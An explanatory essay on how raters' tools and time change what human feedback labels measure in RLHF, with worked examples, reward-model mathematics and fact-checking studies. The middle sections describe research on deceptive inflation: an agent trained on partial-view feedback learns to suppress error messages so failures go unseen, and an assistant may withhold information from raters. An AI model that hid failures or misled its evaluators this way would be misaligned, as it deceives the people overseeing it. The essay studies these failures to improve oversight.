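# How raters' tools and time change what a human feedback label measures

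## What a feedback label is and what a rater may have to hand

A human feedback label is one person's recorded judgment of something an AI system has written. It may be a choice between two answers, a score, or a verdict on whether a claim is accurate. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect these labels in bulk to train and test the models. Raters, the people who give the labels, work under quite different conditions. Some have only the text on the screen and little time. Others may search the web, read documents the company supplies, use a calculator, run the code in an answer, or consult an AI assistant. Two raters with the same instructions but different tools can in good faith give opposite labels to the same pair of answers, and a model trained on one set of labels will then behave differently from one trained on the other.

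### From a judgment to a trained model

Suppose a teacher preparing a lesson on saving asks a chatbot for the year in which Britain's Post Office Savings Bank opened, the value of £2,000 after ten years at 4% compound interest, and a short script that averages a list of monthly deposits. The chatbot produces two answers. Answer A is friendly and well laid out. It gives the correct year, 1861, but the wrong value for the savings, £2,800. That is the result with simple interest of £80 a year; compound interest gives 2,000 × 1.04^10, or about £2,960. A's script works on ordinary lists but crashes on an empty one, because it divides by the number of deposits. Answer B is curt. It gives the wrong year, 1871, but the correct value for the savings and a script that handles an empty list.

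A rater reads two answers to a prompt and picks one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write the resulting record as four items: the prompt, the two answers, and a 0 or 1 for the rater's choice. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he still updates, also describes interfaces with five-point and eight-point preference scales and the thumbs-up button in chat products, though developers often reduce the finer scales to a plain choice before training. The record used for training does not include what the rater looked up, worked out or guessed.

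The standard use of such records is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer. Finally, they have the language model write many answers, score each with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, but they depend on the labels just as much. RLHF is now only one part of the training that comes after a model first learns from web text. For tasks where a program can check the result, developers also use reinforcement learning without any rater, and Lambert thinks preference training contributes mainly to style and to tastes that are hard to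 put into numbers. An answer to the teacher's question mixes checkable content with style, and one label covers its date, sum, code and tone.

To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The formula assumes that each answer has a positive strength p and that A wins with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each p as e^r gives the version above. With equal scores, the model predicts an even split. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A's score is higher by 2, about 88%. In training, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. When A leads by 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater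 chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, in which case training narrows or reverses the lead.

The score r is the one that best accounts for the choices of certain raters under certain conditions. If 73 of 100 unaided raters pick answer A, its score is about 1 higher than the other answer's. If another 100 raters have calculators and only 27 of them pick A, its score is about 1 lower, although the answers are the same. The mathematics does not support reading r as the amount of quality in an answer. Adding the same constant to both scores changes no prediction, so r has no zero point, and Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a reward model needs only to put answers in the right order. A comparison can train the model even if both answers are wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep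 learning, treats the formula as a local approximation to a complex feedback process.

### Toolset, construct, reliability and validity

The evaluator toolset is everything a rater may use while judging: search, supplied sources, a calculator, code execution, AI help and time. Time is included because a search engine is of little use to someone with a minute per item. AI systems can also act as raters, and developers have to specify their toolset in software. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes an AI rater that first decides whether any tool suits the answer. It can then split the text into factual claims and search the web for each, or run code to test programs and mathematics. It judges unaided if no tool fits. A human rater's toolset may be specified only by a line in the instructions, or may be whatever the rater has open in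 another browser tab.

Measurement theory, the branch of social science that deals with quantities nobody can observe directly, can be applied to this equipment. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) distinguish a concept from the instrument that measures it and from the resulting measurements. They count annotation guidelines and scoring rules as instruments, and treat the choice of raters as part of building one. By the same reasoning, a calculator on the rater's desk is part of the instrument. Wallach and colleagues also warn that an instrument with good evidence behind it in one context may fail in another.

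The construct is the quality a label should measure, such as truth, usefulness or how much the user likes the response. Instructions often name it with a word that raters interpret differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Each rater could be consistent, so asking them the same question twice would not reveal the difference in interpretation.

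A measurement is reliable if it is consistent and valid if it measures the right thing. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, quote the questions "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity. Their simplest example is measuring a person's height with a ruler. Repeated readings differ slightly, but their average approaches the true height if the ruler is accurate. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their heights, men more often and by more, and collecting more profiles doesn't correct this. Noise is error that varies between readings and averages out, while bias is error that the readings share and that remains after averaging.

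Liu and colleagues model the noisy case with a rater who sometimes flips a coin instead of reading. If careful raters choose answer A 73% of the time and one label in five is a coin flip, A still leads, but its share falls to about 68% and its lead in r falls from 1 to about 0.77. Liu and colleagues cite reports of noise above 20% in many preference datasets. That figure is hard to interpret because they also hold that a preference usually has no single true label, and some of the apparent noise may be honest differences in taste.

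Feedback labels are important, but how reliable they are in practice is less clear. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers do not report agreement between raters in their methods sections. In an experiment in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people failed to notice 91% of the cases in which the experimenter had secretly swapped their stated preference for the opposite one. This is evidence that people keep poor track of their own choices, but it does not measure how often they would have chosen differently a second time. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at inconsistency more directly. When they removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, so the inconsistency had not averaged out.

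Differences in raters' tools complicate these checks. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) defines reliability as agreement under the same conditions, so if one rater had a search engine and the other did not, their disagreement over the Savings Bank does not measure reliability.

### One pair of answers, five raters

The table shows raters' choices on the teacher's question with each of five toolsets. The choices are illustrative and assume attentive raters who prefer pleasant prose unless they know of a reason not to.

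| Toolset | What the rater can establish | Likely choice | What the label reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools, ample time | The answers disagree on the year and the sum; A reads better | A | Which answer a careful reader finds more convincing |
| Search | The bank opened in 1861 | A | Which answer has the date right, plus the reader's impression of the rest |
| Calculator | The savings come to about £2,960 | B | Which answer has the sum right, plus the reader's impression of the rest |
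| Code execution | A's script crashes on an empty list | B | Which script survives the inputs the rater tried |
| One minute, no tools | A is friendlier and tidier | A | Which answer looks better at a glance |

An unaided rater judging the savings answer is worse off than one who simply doesn't know, because a quick mental check supports the wrong answer. The rater works out that 4% of £2,000 is £80, multiplies by ten years to get £800, and arrives at £2,800, which leaves out compound interest. Many raters would take the same shortcut, so the error is a bias, and asking a thousand of them would only strengthen the reward model's preference for the wrong answer.

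Search makes the label more accurate about the date, which strengthens the preference for the answer with two faults over the answer with one. A single tool helps the rater judge one part of an answer, but the label applies to the whole answer, including the parts the rater didn't examine. How much the calculator and the code runner help also depends on how the rater uses them. Someone who types in 2,000 × 0.04 × 10 will get £800 and accept it, and someone who runs the script only on an ordinary list will see it work. Even a rater with every tool and plenty of time would still have to decide whether a wrong year matters more to a teacher than a wrong sum and a fragile script.

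### Three effects of a tool

A tool can reduce noise without changing the average judgment. If raters understand compound interest and work it out on paper, some will make arithmetic errors in no particular direction. A calculator removes those errors, so it takes fewer raters to estimate the same average.

A tool can also give raters information they could not get from the answer itself. For example, raters who do not know when a bank was founded cannot work out the year from an answer's wording. They will either split at random or, more worryingly, lean together towards whichever answer sounds more confident. With search, they can look up the date. The label is meant to measure whether the date is true in both cases, but averaging over any number of these raters without search would not have established that.

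The remaining effect is that tools and time change the question the rater answers. If raters are told to pick the answer they would rather receive, those without aids respond much as the teacher would on first reading. With a code runner and ten minutes, they tend to pick the answer that holds up under inspection. Both judgments are worth knowing, and the second label is not a corrected version of the first. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) raises a similar concern about experiments on people who work with AI assistance, where the tool can change the task itself and a higher score may not mean more skill.

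Educational testing has dealt with this problem for decades. Lovett (2025), in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, a training module for test developers, separates the target skills that a test should measure from the access skills that a student needs to take it. A calculator does not affect the target skills in a history exam, but it supplies the target skill in a mental arithmetic exam. Whether extra time changes what a test measures depends on whether speed is a target skill. Testing professionals call changes that keep scores comparable "accommodations" and changes that do not "modifications", but Lovett concedes that it is often unclear in practice which term applies, and that only data can settle it. The parallel with raters is imperfect, since the student is being measured and the rater is part of the instrument, but the same caution about comparability applies.

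A rough way to tell whether a tool has revealed something or changed the question is to show raters what it found and ask whether their earlier label was a mistake. Most would agree that it was if the label depended on the year of the bank, but they might reasonably stand by a label that recorded which answer they had enjoyed reading. A tool can reveal something and change the question at the same time, and often will when the instruction asks only which answer is "better".

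### What the rater is there to do

Whether a change in the question a rater answers is a loss depends on why the rater was asked. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Under extension, raters judge as the system's designers would if they had the time, and the designers may overrule them when the two disagree. Under evidence, a rater's judgment is a reason to believe something, either a plain fact or a fact about what a community thinks, so designers would be irrational to ignore it. Under authority, raters settle a matter because the designers have handed part of the decision to them as a representative group, which Coyne likens to a "mini-legislature".

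All of these appear in published work, but seldom by name. In an example of extension, OpenAI's InstructGPT team wrote in 2022 that it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences, and it marked down applicants who agreed with those researchers less than 75% of the time. The same year, Anthropic's team let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne classes this as evidence, though one could also read it as deference to the raters and so as a step towards authority. A clearer case of authority is "jury learning", a method that lets a developer choose which groups of people decide a classification, and in what proportion.

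The roles need different quality checks. Gold labels, which developers treat as correct when scoring other labels, are a suitable check on extension when the designers write them. Agreement between raters is a sensible check on extension and on evidence about facts, but not on authority, where raters can be expected to disagree.

Coyne recommends splitting the rater's task into separate dimensions and choosing the rater's role for each one. Factual accuracy calls for evidence, style mostly for extension, and political controversy for authority. Under that scheme, raters should supply evidence about the teacher's date, sum and script, while the designers can decide by their own taste how friendly the chatbot should sound. A single choice between A and B mixes these roles. InstructGPT's instruction to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" also mixed them, since it left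 open whether raters should apply company policy, their own convictions or the standards of people around them. A rater who thinks the job is to establish the year will want a search engine, but one who is standing in for a busy teacher may have good reason not to use it.

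## How a label depends on what the rater can see

In 2017 researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched it on video. Some raters approved of clips in which the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's position that looked like a grasp. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites the case as an early example of feedback that went wrong because of a false belief, since the raters knew what they wanted but misjudged what they had seen. More raters watching the same video would probably have made the same mistake, but a second camera would have shown that the hand wasn't holding the ball.

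Someone who rates a chatbot's answer can see the whole text but not the facts that make it true or false. A search engine or a calculator helps the rater check those facts.

### From what the rater sees to what the rater picks

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a mathematical model of raters who see only part of what matters. They had AI agents in mind, whose work on a computer the rater follows through a log, but the model fits a chatbot's answer too. Let s stand for the full situation, here the text together with the facts that bear on it, and let G(s) be its true worth by the rater's own standards. The rater sees only an observation, o = O(s). From it the rater forms a belief B(s | o), a probability for each situation that could lie behind the observation, and works out an expected worth:

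V(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) · G(s)

The rater then tends to pick the answer with the higher expected worth, following the Bradley–Terry formula with each score r equal to β times the expected worth. The number β sets how consistently the rater picks the answer that seems better, from half the time when β is zero to almost always when β is very high.

Developers usually train a reward model as if raters saw everything. Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations, such a model learns G_obs(s) = V(O(s)), up to an additive constant. The model therefore learns how good each answer looks to the raters. This matches the answer's true worth only where the raters' expectations are right.

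In this model, giving the rater a tool makes the observation function finer. Without search, a true date and a false one have the same expected worth because the rater can't tell them apart, as they could with search. A calculator lets the rater tell right sums from wrong ones but doesn't help with dates. If the tools let the rater distinguish all situations that differ in worth, and the rater understood the results, G_obs would equal G. But a rater may have an entire mathematical proof to read and still lack the competence to judge it, as Lang and Forré point out. Some of what matters also can't be looked up. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes the hidden information that Lang and colleagues study from a different problem, in which people mispredict what will happen once they act on an answer.

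### Looking up one figure

Suppose answer A depends on a key figure. A is worth 1 if the figure is right and −1 if it is wrong, and such figures are right 70% of the time. Answer B avoids the figure and is worth 0.2 either way. Raters know all this, and their β is 5.

Without a lookup, A's expected worth is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. This is 0.2 more than B's, so a rater picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%. With a lookup, the rater learns whether A is worth 1 or −1, and the exponent becomes −4 or 6 respectively.

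| | Figure right (70% of items) | Figure wrong (30% of items) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins, no lookup | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| A wins, with lookup | 98% | 0.25% | 69% |
| Label names the better answer, no lookup | 73% | 27% | 59% |
| Label names the better answer, with lookup | 98% | 99.75% | 99% |

The lookup turns a label that does not depend on the figure into one that depends on it almost entirely, yet A's overall win rate changes by only about four points. A developer who looked only at the win rates from 500 comparisons with search and 500 without it could not distinguish that gap from sampling error, and might well conclude that search makes no difference and stop paying for it.

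Agreement between raters can mislead in the same way. Two unaided raters would agree on 61% of these items, and an unaided rater would agree with an aided one on 59%, so the disagreement between aided and unaided raters looks ordinary. The developer can see the change only by comparing aided raters with each other, who agree on 97% of items, or by splitting the win rate by whether the figure was right. Splitting the win rate requires somebody to have looked up the figures.

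### What training makes of the gap

Suppose a chatbot trained on these labels can tell whether its figure is right, as models sometimes can. Its best policy is to give A when the figure is right and B when it is wrong, which is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 on average. But an unaided rater values every A at 0.4 and every B at 0.2, so this policy appears to be worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.34, while always giving the figure appears to be worth 0.4. Training therefore favours always giving the figure, although its true average is 0.4 and the best policy's is 0.76.

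Lang and colleagues use the term policy for a way of behaving, written π. They write J(π) for its true average worth and J_obs(π) for the average worth that raters perceive. They then measure how far raters misjudge each situation:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), the overestimate

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)), the underestimate

Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages of these errors under a policy. With them, Lang and colleagues define two ways for training to go wrong, each relative to a reference policy π_ref:

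- Deceptive inflation: Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). Raters overestimate the policy more, and it looks better to them.
- Overjustification: Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). Raters underestimate the policy less, but it is truly worse, because it gives up something of value to make its merits visible.

Behaviour counts as "deceptive" here, even without intent, if it systematically produces false beliefs and training rewards it for doing so. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it proving how much work got done, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

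The lookup example can show overjustification if the chatbot has a third option when its figure is right. It can give a long derivation that lets an unaided rater confirm the figure from the text alone. The extra reading makes the answer worth 0.9 instead of 1.

| Chatbot's behaviour | J | J_obs (no lookup) | Ē⁺ | Ē⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure when right, B when wrong | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.42 |
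| Figure always | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Figure with derivation when right, bare figure when wrong | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0 |

Compared with the careful chatbot in the top row, the chatbot that always gives the figure shows deceptive inflation. The chatbot in the bottom row shows both faults and is the worst of the three, yet it scores highest under unaided labels. If raters can look the figure up, J_obs equals J in every row and training favours the careful chatbot. The lookup also removes the reason for the derivation, since raters can now tell that a correct figure is correct without one.

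The main theorem of Lang and colleagues makes this general. Assume again that observations contain no randomness. Take a policy that looks best to raters but is not truly best, and compare it with a truly best policy that does not look best. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. In any situation the overestimate minus the underestimate is just G_obs − G, so on average

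Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so J_obs − J is larger for it. This difference equals the policy's overestimates minus its underestimates, so its overestimates must be larger, its underestimates smaller, or both. Larger overestimates with a higher J_obs are called deceptive inflation, and smaller underestimates with a lower J are called overjustification.

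The result is close to an accounting identity, and it doesn't quantify the harm to expect. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate it as an inequality in which the inferior policy must gain at least as much from raters' errors as it loses in true worth.

Lang and colleagues also ran two small simulations with an artificial rater who reads only a log. In the first, an agent has to install graphics software and can suppress error messages, so a failed installation can leave no trace in the log. If the rater is too trusting of a silent log, the agent learns to suppress the errors. In the second, a successful installation is silent by default, but the agent can switch on a long report that the rater would rather not read. If the rater is too suspicious of silence, the agent learns to produce the report. The level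 of trust at which the agent's behaviour switched matched the theory exactly in the first simulation and with four exceptions in the second. These are toy environments with a handful of possible actions, so the results confirm the mechanism but are weak evidence of how often it operates in a commercial chatbot.

The gap between J_obs and J would close without any tool if raters knew exactly how the chatbot behaves and reasoned perfectly from it. Raters who knew that the careful chatbot gives a figure only when the figure is right would value it at 1 without checking. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. A chatbot's behaviour changes during training, and a rater who learned last month that 70% of its figures hold up may be using an outdated rate.

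### More raters with the same view

Without giving raters a tool, a majority vote can reduce noise in their labels if their errors are independent. For example, if each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 98%.

Unaided raters in the lookup example don't fit this description. They choose independently, but all of them lean towards A whether or not the figure is right. A majority of five picks A about 88% of the time, so on items where the figure is wrong, the majority picks the better answer only 12% of the time, compared with 27% for a single rater. With enough raters, the majority picks A every time, which is correct on 70% of items. Adding more raters can't improve on that, whereas one rater with a lookup is correct on 99% of items.

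When raters all lack the same information, even a large number of labels may not show a developer what they value. Unaided comparisons of A and B reveal only A's expected value relative to B. Suppose the figure has a 70% chance of being right. A rater who assigns 1 to a right figure and −1 to a wrong one gets an expected value of 0.4. So does a rater who doesn't care about accuracy and assigns 0.4 to both, and so does one who prefers errors and assigns −0.2 to a right figure and 1.8 to a wrong one. All three raters would produce the same labels. Lang and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can remain after infinitely many comparisons, even when the developer knows exactly what raters believe. Raters can't always resolve it by choosing more shrewdly, either. In one of their examples, the best action looks identical to a worse one but occasionally leads to a third, recognisable outcome, and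 no pattern of choices by the rater brings training to the best action.

Knowing what raters believed sometimes helps. Lang and colleagues repeated their installation simulations in four settings, and standard training reached the truly best behaviour in none of them. Training that accounted for the rater's limited view reached it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. Their method needs all of the rater's beliefs as input, but they concede that nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complex environment.

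Lang and Forré replace those beliefs with a more manageable model, in which a rater thinks in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid, simple or insecure. The rater judges the code by adding up the features they believe are present, each weighted by how much they like or dislike it. In one example, raters see four pieces of code and miss a security hole in one of them. Because they never notice a hole, their feedback is compatible with a reward function that scores code higher for having holes. Adding a fifth piece of code, in which raters do spot the hole, removes the ambiguity. The developer can then work out how much raters dislike holes and apply that to the one they still miss.

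This only requires raters to notice each kind of fault on some items, so equipping them well on a fraction of the data might be enough. But the developer must know which faults the raters noticed and which they missed. Lang and Forré suggest that a language model could simulate what raters believe, for instance by prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator. They describe this as the most speculative part of their proposal and report no experiments.

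### Why free information should help

Decision theory offers a general reason to expect better labels from better-equipped raters. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a coherent decision-maker who can collect evidence at no cost before choosing will never expect to do worse by collecting it. The idea is older. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and to a 1931 article by Hosiasson. If e stands for what a lookup might show, the argument comes down to one inequality:

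max over answers of [Σ_e P(e) · V(answer | e)] ≤ Σ_e P(e) · [max over answers of V(answer | e)]

On the left, the rater picks one answer without seeing the lookup result, while on the right, the rater sees the result first and then picks the best answer for it. The right side cannot be smaller, because the rater there could always ignore the result, and it is strictly larger if some result would change the choice. In the lookup example, an ideal chooser without search picks A and expects 0.4. With search, the same chooser picks A when the figure is right and B when it is wrong, and expects 0.76.

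Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, asked when one source of information is better than another for every possible decision. He used a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, in which one experiment is more informative than another if, whatever the decision and the stakes, it allows every level of expected loss that the other allows. He proved that the first experiment is more informative if one can reproduce the second's results by adding random noise to the first's, without any further knowledge of the truth. He proved the converse only for two possible states of the world. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes and extended it to the rest.

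By this standard, a rater with search and a calculator is at least as well informed as a rater with only one of them. The standard can't rank search against the calculator, because adding noise to what one provides, such as a date, can't reproduce what the other provides, such as a sum. Which one improves labels more depends on what people ask the chatbot.

Good's result is about the average over everything the evidence might show, so a true fact can still push a particular choice the wrong way, as the savings bank's opening year did for the rater with search.

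### Where real raters depart from the ideal

Lookups are seldom free. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, reports the usual view that apparent exceptions to Good's principle conceal a cost of learning. In rating work, a rater paid per item loses income with every search, while the developer gets the benefit of the better label. Good's principle also concerns only the rater's own payoff. If pay depends on agreement with colleagues, a rater who discovers that A's popular figure is wrong may earn more by voting for A anyway.

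The ideal reasoner also knows how reliable each source is and adjusts beliefs by the right amount. People may trust a poor page or misread a good one, and in some experiments searching has misled them. Many raters would also have no definite probability to adjust. Someone new to a subject may have no idea whether such figures are right 70% or 30% of the time, and *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's theorem does not hold for people with such imprecise beliefs.

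Philosophers dispute the theorem even for precise reasoners. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion clearly false. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that you should make your act depend on the answer to a question, and that gathering information is rational only when it is a way of doing so. This advice suits rating work well. If a rater has already settled on A and searches only because the instructions require it, the search adds expense without changing the label.

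A less obvious failure comes from the choice rule. Good's chooser always takes the better option, but a rater with a β of 5 makes mistakes, and makes more of them when the options are close. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an AI assistant may have reason to withhold information from such a person, because complete information can raise the error rate. Suppose response A contains a figure that is equally likely to be right or wrong, and A beats B by 1.9 if the figure is right and by 0.1 if it is wrong. An unaided rater sees an average lead of 1.0 and picks A 99.3% of the time. A rater who can look up the figure picks A almost always when it is right but only 62% of the time when it is wrong, or 81% overall. The error rate rises from under 1% to 19%. Most of these mistakes lose only 0.1 each, but the average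 loss still nearly triples, from 0.007 to 0.019. A fall in accuracy after raters receive a tool may therefore mean that the tool has revealed how close some pairs were.

Finally, Good considered one person in a world that doesn't change, whereas a chatbot in training changes in response to its labels. Emmons and colleagues note that in games between parties with competing interests, information that everyone shares can leave every player worse off. Something similar can happen even if the chatbot has no interests of its own, because training moves it towards whatever raters reward. If raters can check dates but not sums, the chatbot's dates will improve, but its sums will drift towards whatever looks right to raters who can't check them.

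## Raters who search for facts themselves

The last section's arithmetic assumed that a lookup always returned the truth and that the rater understood it. A rater with a web browser has to find the truth among pages of mixed quality, often for little pay. In experiments, searching has improved judgments in some cases and worsened them in others. Most of these experiments used news articles or politicians' statements instead of chatbot answers, but the rater's work is much the same.

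### From a claim to a verdict

A rater who searches for facts first has to choose which claims to check, and even a short answer contains many. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had annotators split chatbot biographies of about 110 to 155 words into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. The biographies had between 26 and 41 facts each. Suppose a biography has 35 facts and two are false. A rater who checks five at random will find an error only 27% of the time. A rater who checks the first five will probably do worse, because Min and colleagues found that later facts were wrong significantly more often. As chatbots improve, spot checks find errors less often because there are fewer to find.

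The wording of the rater's query can then affect which pages come up. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, recorded what people typed into Google while judging news articles. About 9% of queries were just the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these queries returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other queries. One false article warned that COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates were causing an "engineered famine". Searches for "famine" without "engineered" returned no unreliable sites, while 63% of searches that included the word did. Reliable outlets are unlikely to use the phrase, so a search engine has little credible material to return, a problem known as a "data void". A rater who pastes a chatbot's sentence into the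 search box runs the same risk. Searching for "Post Office Savings Bank founded 1871" favours pages that repeat the mistake, whereas "when did the Post Office Savings Bank open" doesn't specify a year.

Raters who search for facts also choose which results to use. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) gave about 600 American crowd workers a search engine that the researchers controlled and asked for a link to support each verdict. Only about 15% of the links were the top result, so workers looked down the list, but none went past the first page. Roughly a fifth of the links went to Wikipedia and about an eighth to YouTube.

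Weighing a source is a skill. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) describes research by Wineburg and McGrew that compared how different people do it. Journalists left the page and looked up who was behind it, a habit known as lateral reading. College students, and even history professors, relied more on the page itself and judged less well. Lateral reading seems teachable, since students in a related study searched and reasoned better after two 75-minute lessons. Aslett and colleagues point out that low-quality outlets often reuse each other's stories, so three pages that agree may amount to one source. Lateral reading helps with this problem too.

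Finally, the rater has to decide when to stop searching. Resnick and colleagues allowed up to five minutes of searching per article. Roitero and colleagues paid $1.50 for a questionnaire and eleven statements. At the minimum wage they used to set the price, that covers about twelve minutes of work, or roughly a minute per statement. Their automatic check on effort required only two seconds. A rater who has found nothing when they stop can't easily tell whether the claim is false or the search was poor.

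### When search brought raters closer to journalists

Resnick and colleagues had crowd workers rate how misleading 368 news articles were, on a seven-point scale where 7 was the worst. They randomly assigned the workers to three groups. The first group only skimmed the article. The second also searched for evidence on both sides and pasted a link to the best page they found. The third reviewed up to four links that the second group had submitted. In each group, every article received ratings from 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives. Four journalists rated the same articles, and the researchers tested how well the workers' average predicted a single journalist's rating.

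| | No research | Own search | Others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of one worker with one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Workers needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Workers needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 15.2 | More than 54 |
| Correlation of liberal and conservative averages | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Recruits who passed the qualification test | 41% | 28% | 39% |

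For comparison, two journalists' ratings correlated at 0.65, and the average of three journalists' ratings correlated with a fourth's at 0.73. Searching improved a single worker's rating modestly but made averaging much more effective. Without research, even 54 workers could not match two journalists, which suggests that the workers shared errors that averaging didn't remove. Workers who reviewed other people's links did as well individually as those who searched, but larger groups of them did worse than larger groups of searchers. Resnick and colleagues suspect that reading the same few links gave them correlated errors.

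Two features of the study are reasons to discount some of the gain. The journalists who supplied the gold labels filled in the searchers' version of the form, with the same tools and instructions, so the searchers may have agreed with them partly because both groups had taken on the same task. The searchers' qualification test also had more complicated instructions, and more recruits dropped out or failed. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that those who remained may have been more skilled or diligent.

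Search also helped much less with politics. On 109 political articles, the correlation between one worker and one journalist was 0.42 without research and 0.43 with it. The correlation between liberals and conservatives rose from 0.69 to 0.81, so searching brought the two sides closer to each other without bringing individual workers noticeably closer to the journalists. A developer who measured only agreement between raters would have concluded that search clearly helped.

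### When search raised belief in false news

Aslett and colleagues asked people to rate the central claim of a popular news article as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. A panel of professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and the researchers used the panel's most common verdict as the gold label. Two of the five studies compared people who had to search with a separate group who did not. In the other three, the same people judged an article, searched, and judged it again.

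| Study | Design | False articles called true | True articles called true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups, within 48 hours of publication | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2 | Before and after searching, within 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | As study 2, same articles 3–5 months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Before and after searching, COVID-19 articles within 72 hours | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
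| 5 | Separate groups, search results recorded, within 72 hours | +10.7 | +15 |

The 5.7 points in the first study amount to a 19% increase in the chance of believing a false article. In the second study, 17.6% of the people who had rejected a false article changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed one changed their answer to "false".

As the last column shows, searching made people more inclined to believe articles in general, and true articles were much more common than false ones. Suppose a label counts as correct if it calls a true article true or declines to call a false one true. If the effects in study 1 are weighted by the number of judgments of each kind, search raised the share of correct labels by almost four points, even though it also led people to accept more falsehoods. The same calculation for study 2 gives a change of almost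 zero. Whether search improves a set of labels therefore depends on how many of the claims are false and on what the labels are for. For a developer who wants raters to catch a chatbot's fabrications, the results for false articles matter most, and search made those judgments worse in all five studies.

### Why the two experiments differ

Requiring raters to provide evidence doesn't explain the difference, because both teams asked for links and search terms. Aslett and colleagues told people who couldn't find a trusted source to use the most relevant evidence they found, even from a source they distrusted. That instruction could have led people to rely on bad sources, but the team found similar effects in a further experiment with different instructions.

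The age of the stories doesn't seem to explain why the results differ. Resnick's workers rated articles weeks or months after publication, by which time fact-checkers and reliable outlets could have caught up. But when Aslett and colleagues gave the articles from study 2 to new people three to five months later, searching still raised belief in the false ones by almost as much as before.

The articles are also unlikely to explain the difference. A team that included Aslett selected nearly half of Resnick's articles, in the same months and from the same five kinds of outlet as the articles for studies 1 and 2. Search still helped Resnick's workers on the 98 of these articles that came from outside the mainstream press, reducing the number of workers needed to match one journalist from 16.5 to 3.9.

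Selection may explain part of Resnick's result, but it cannot explain all of Aslett's, because in studies 2 to 4 each person served as their own comparison. In study 5, 62% of the search group dropped out, compared with 20% of the other group, so its larger effects warrant more caution. Study 5 recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Resnick also used, so the choice of platform doesn't obviously explain why the results differ.

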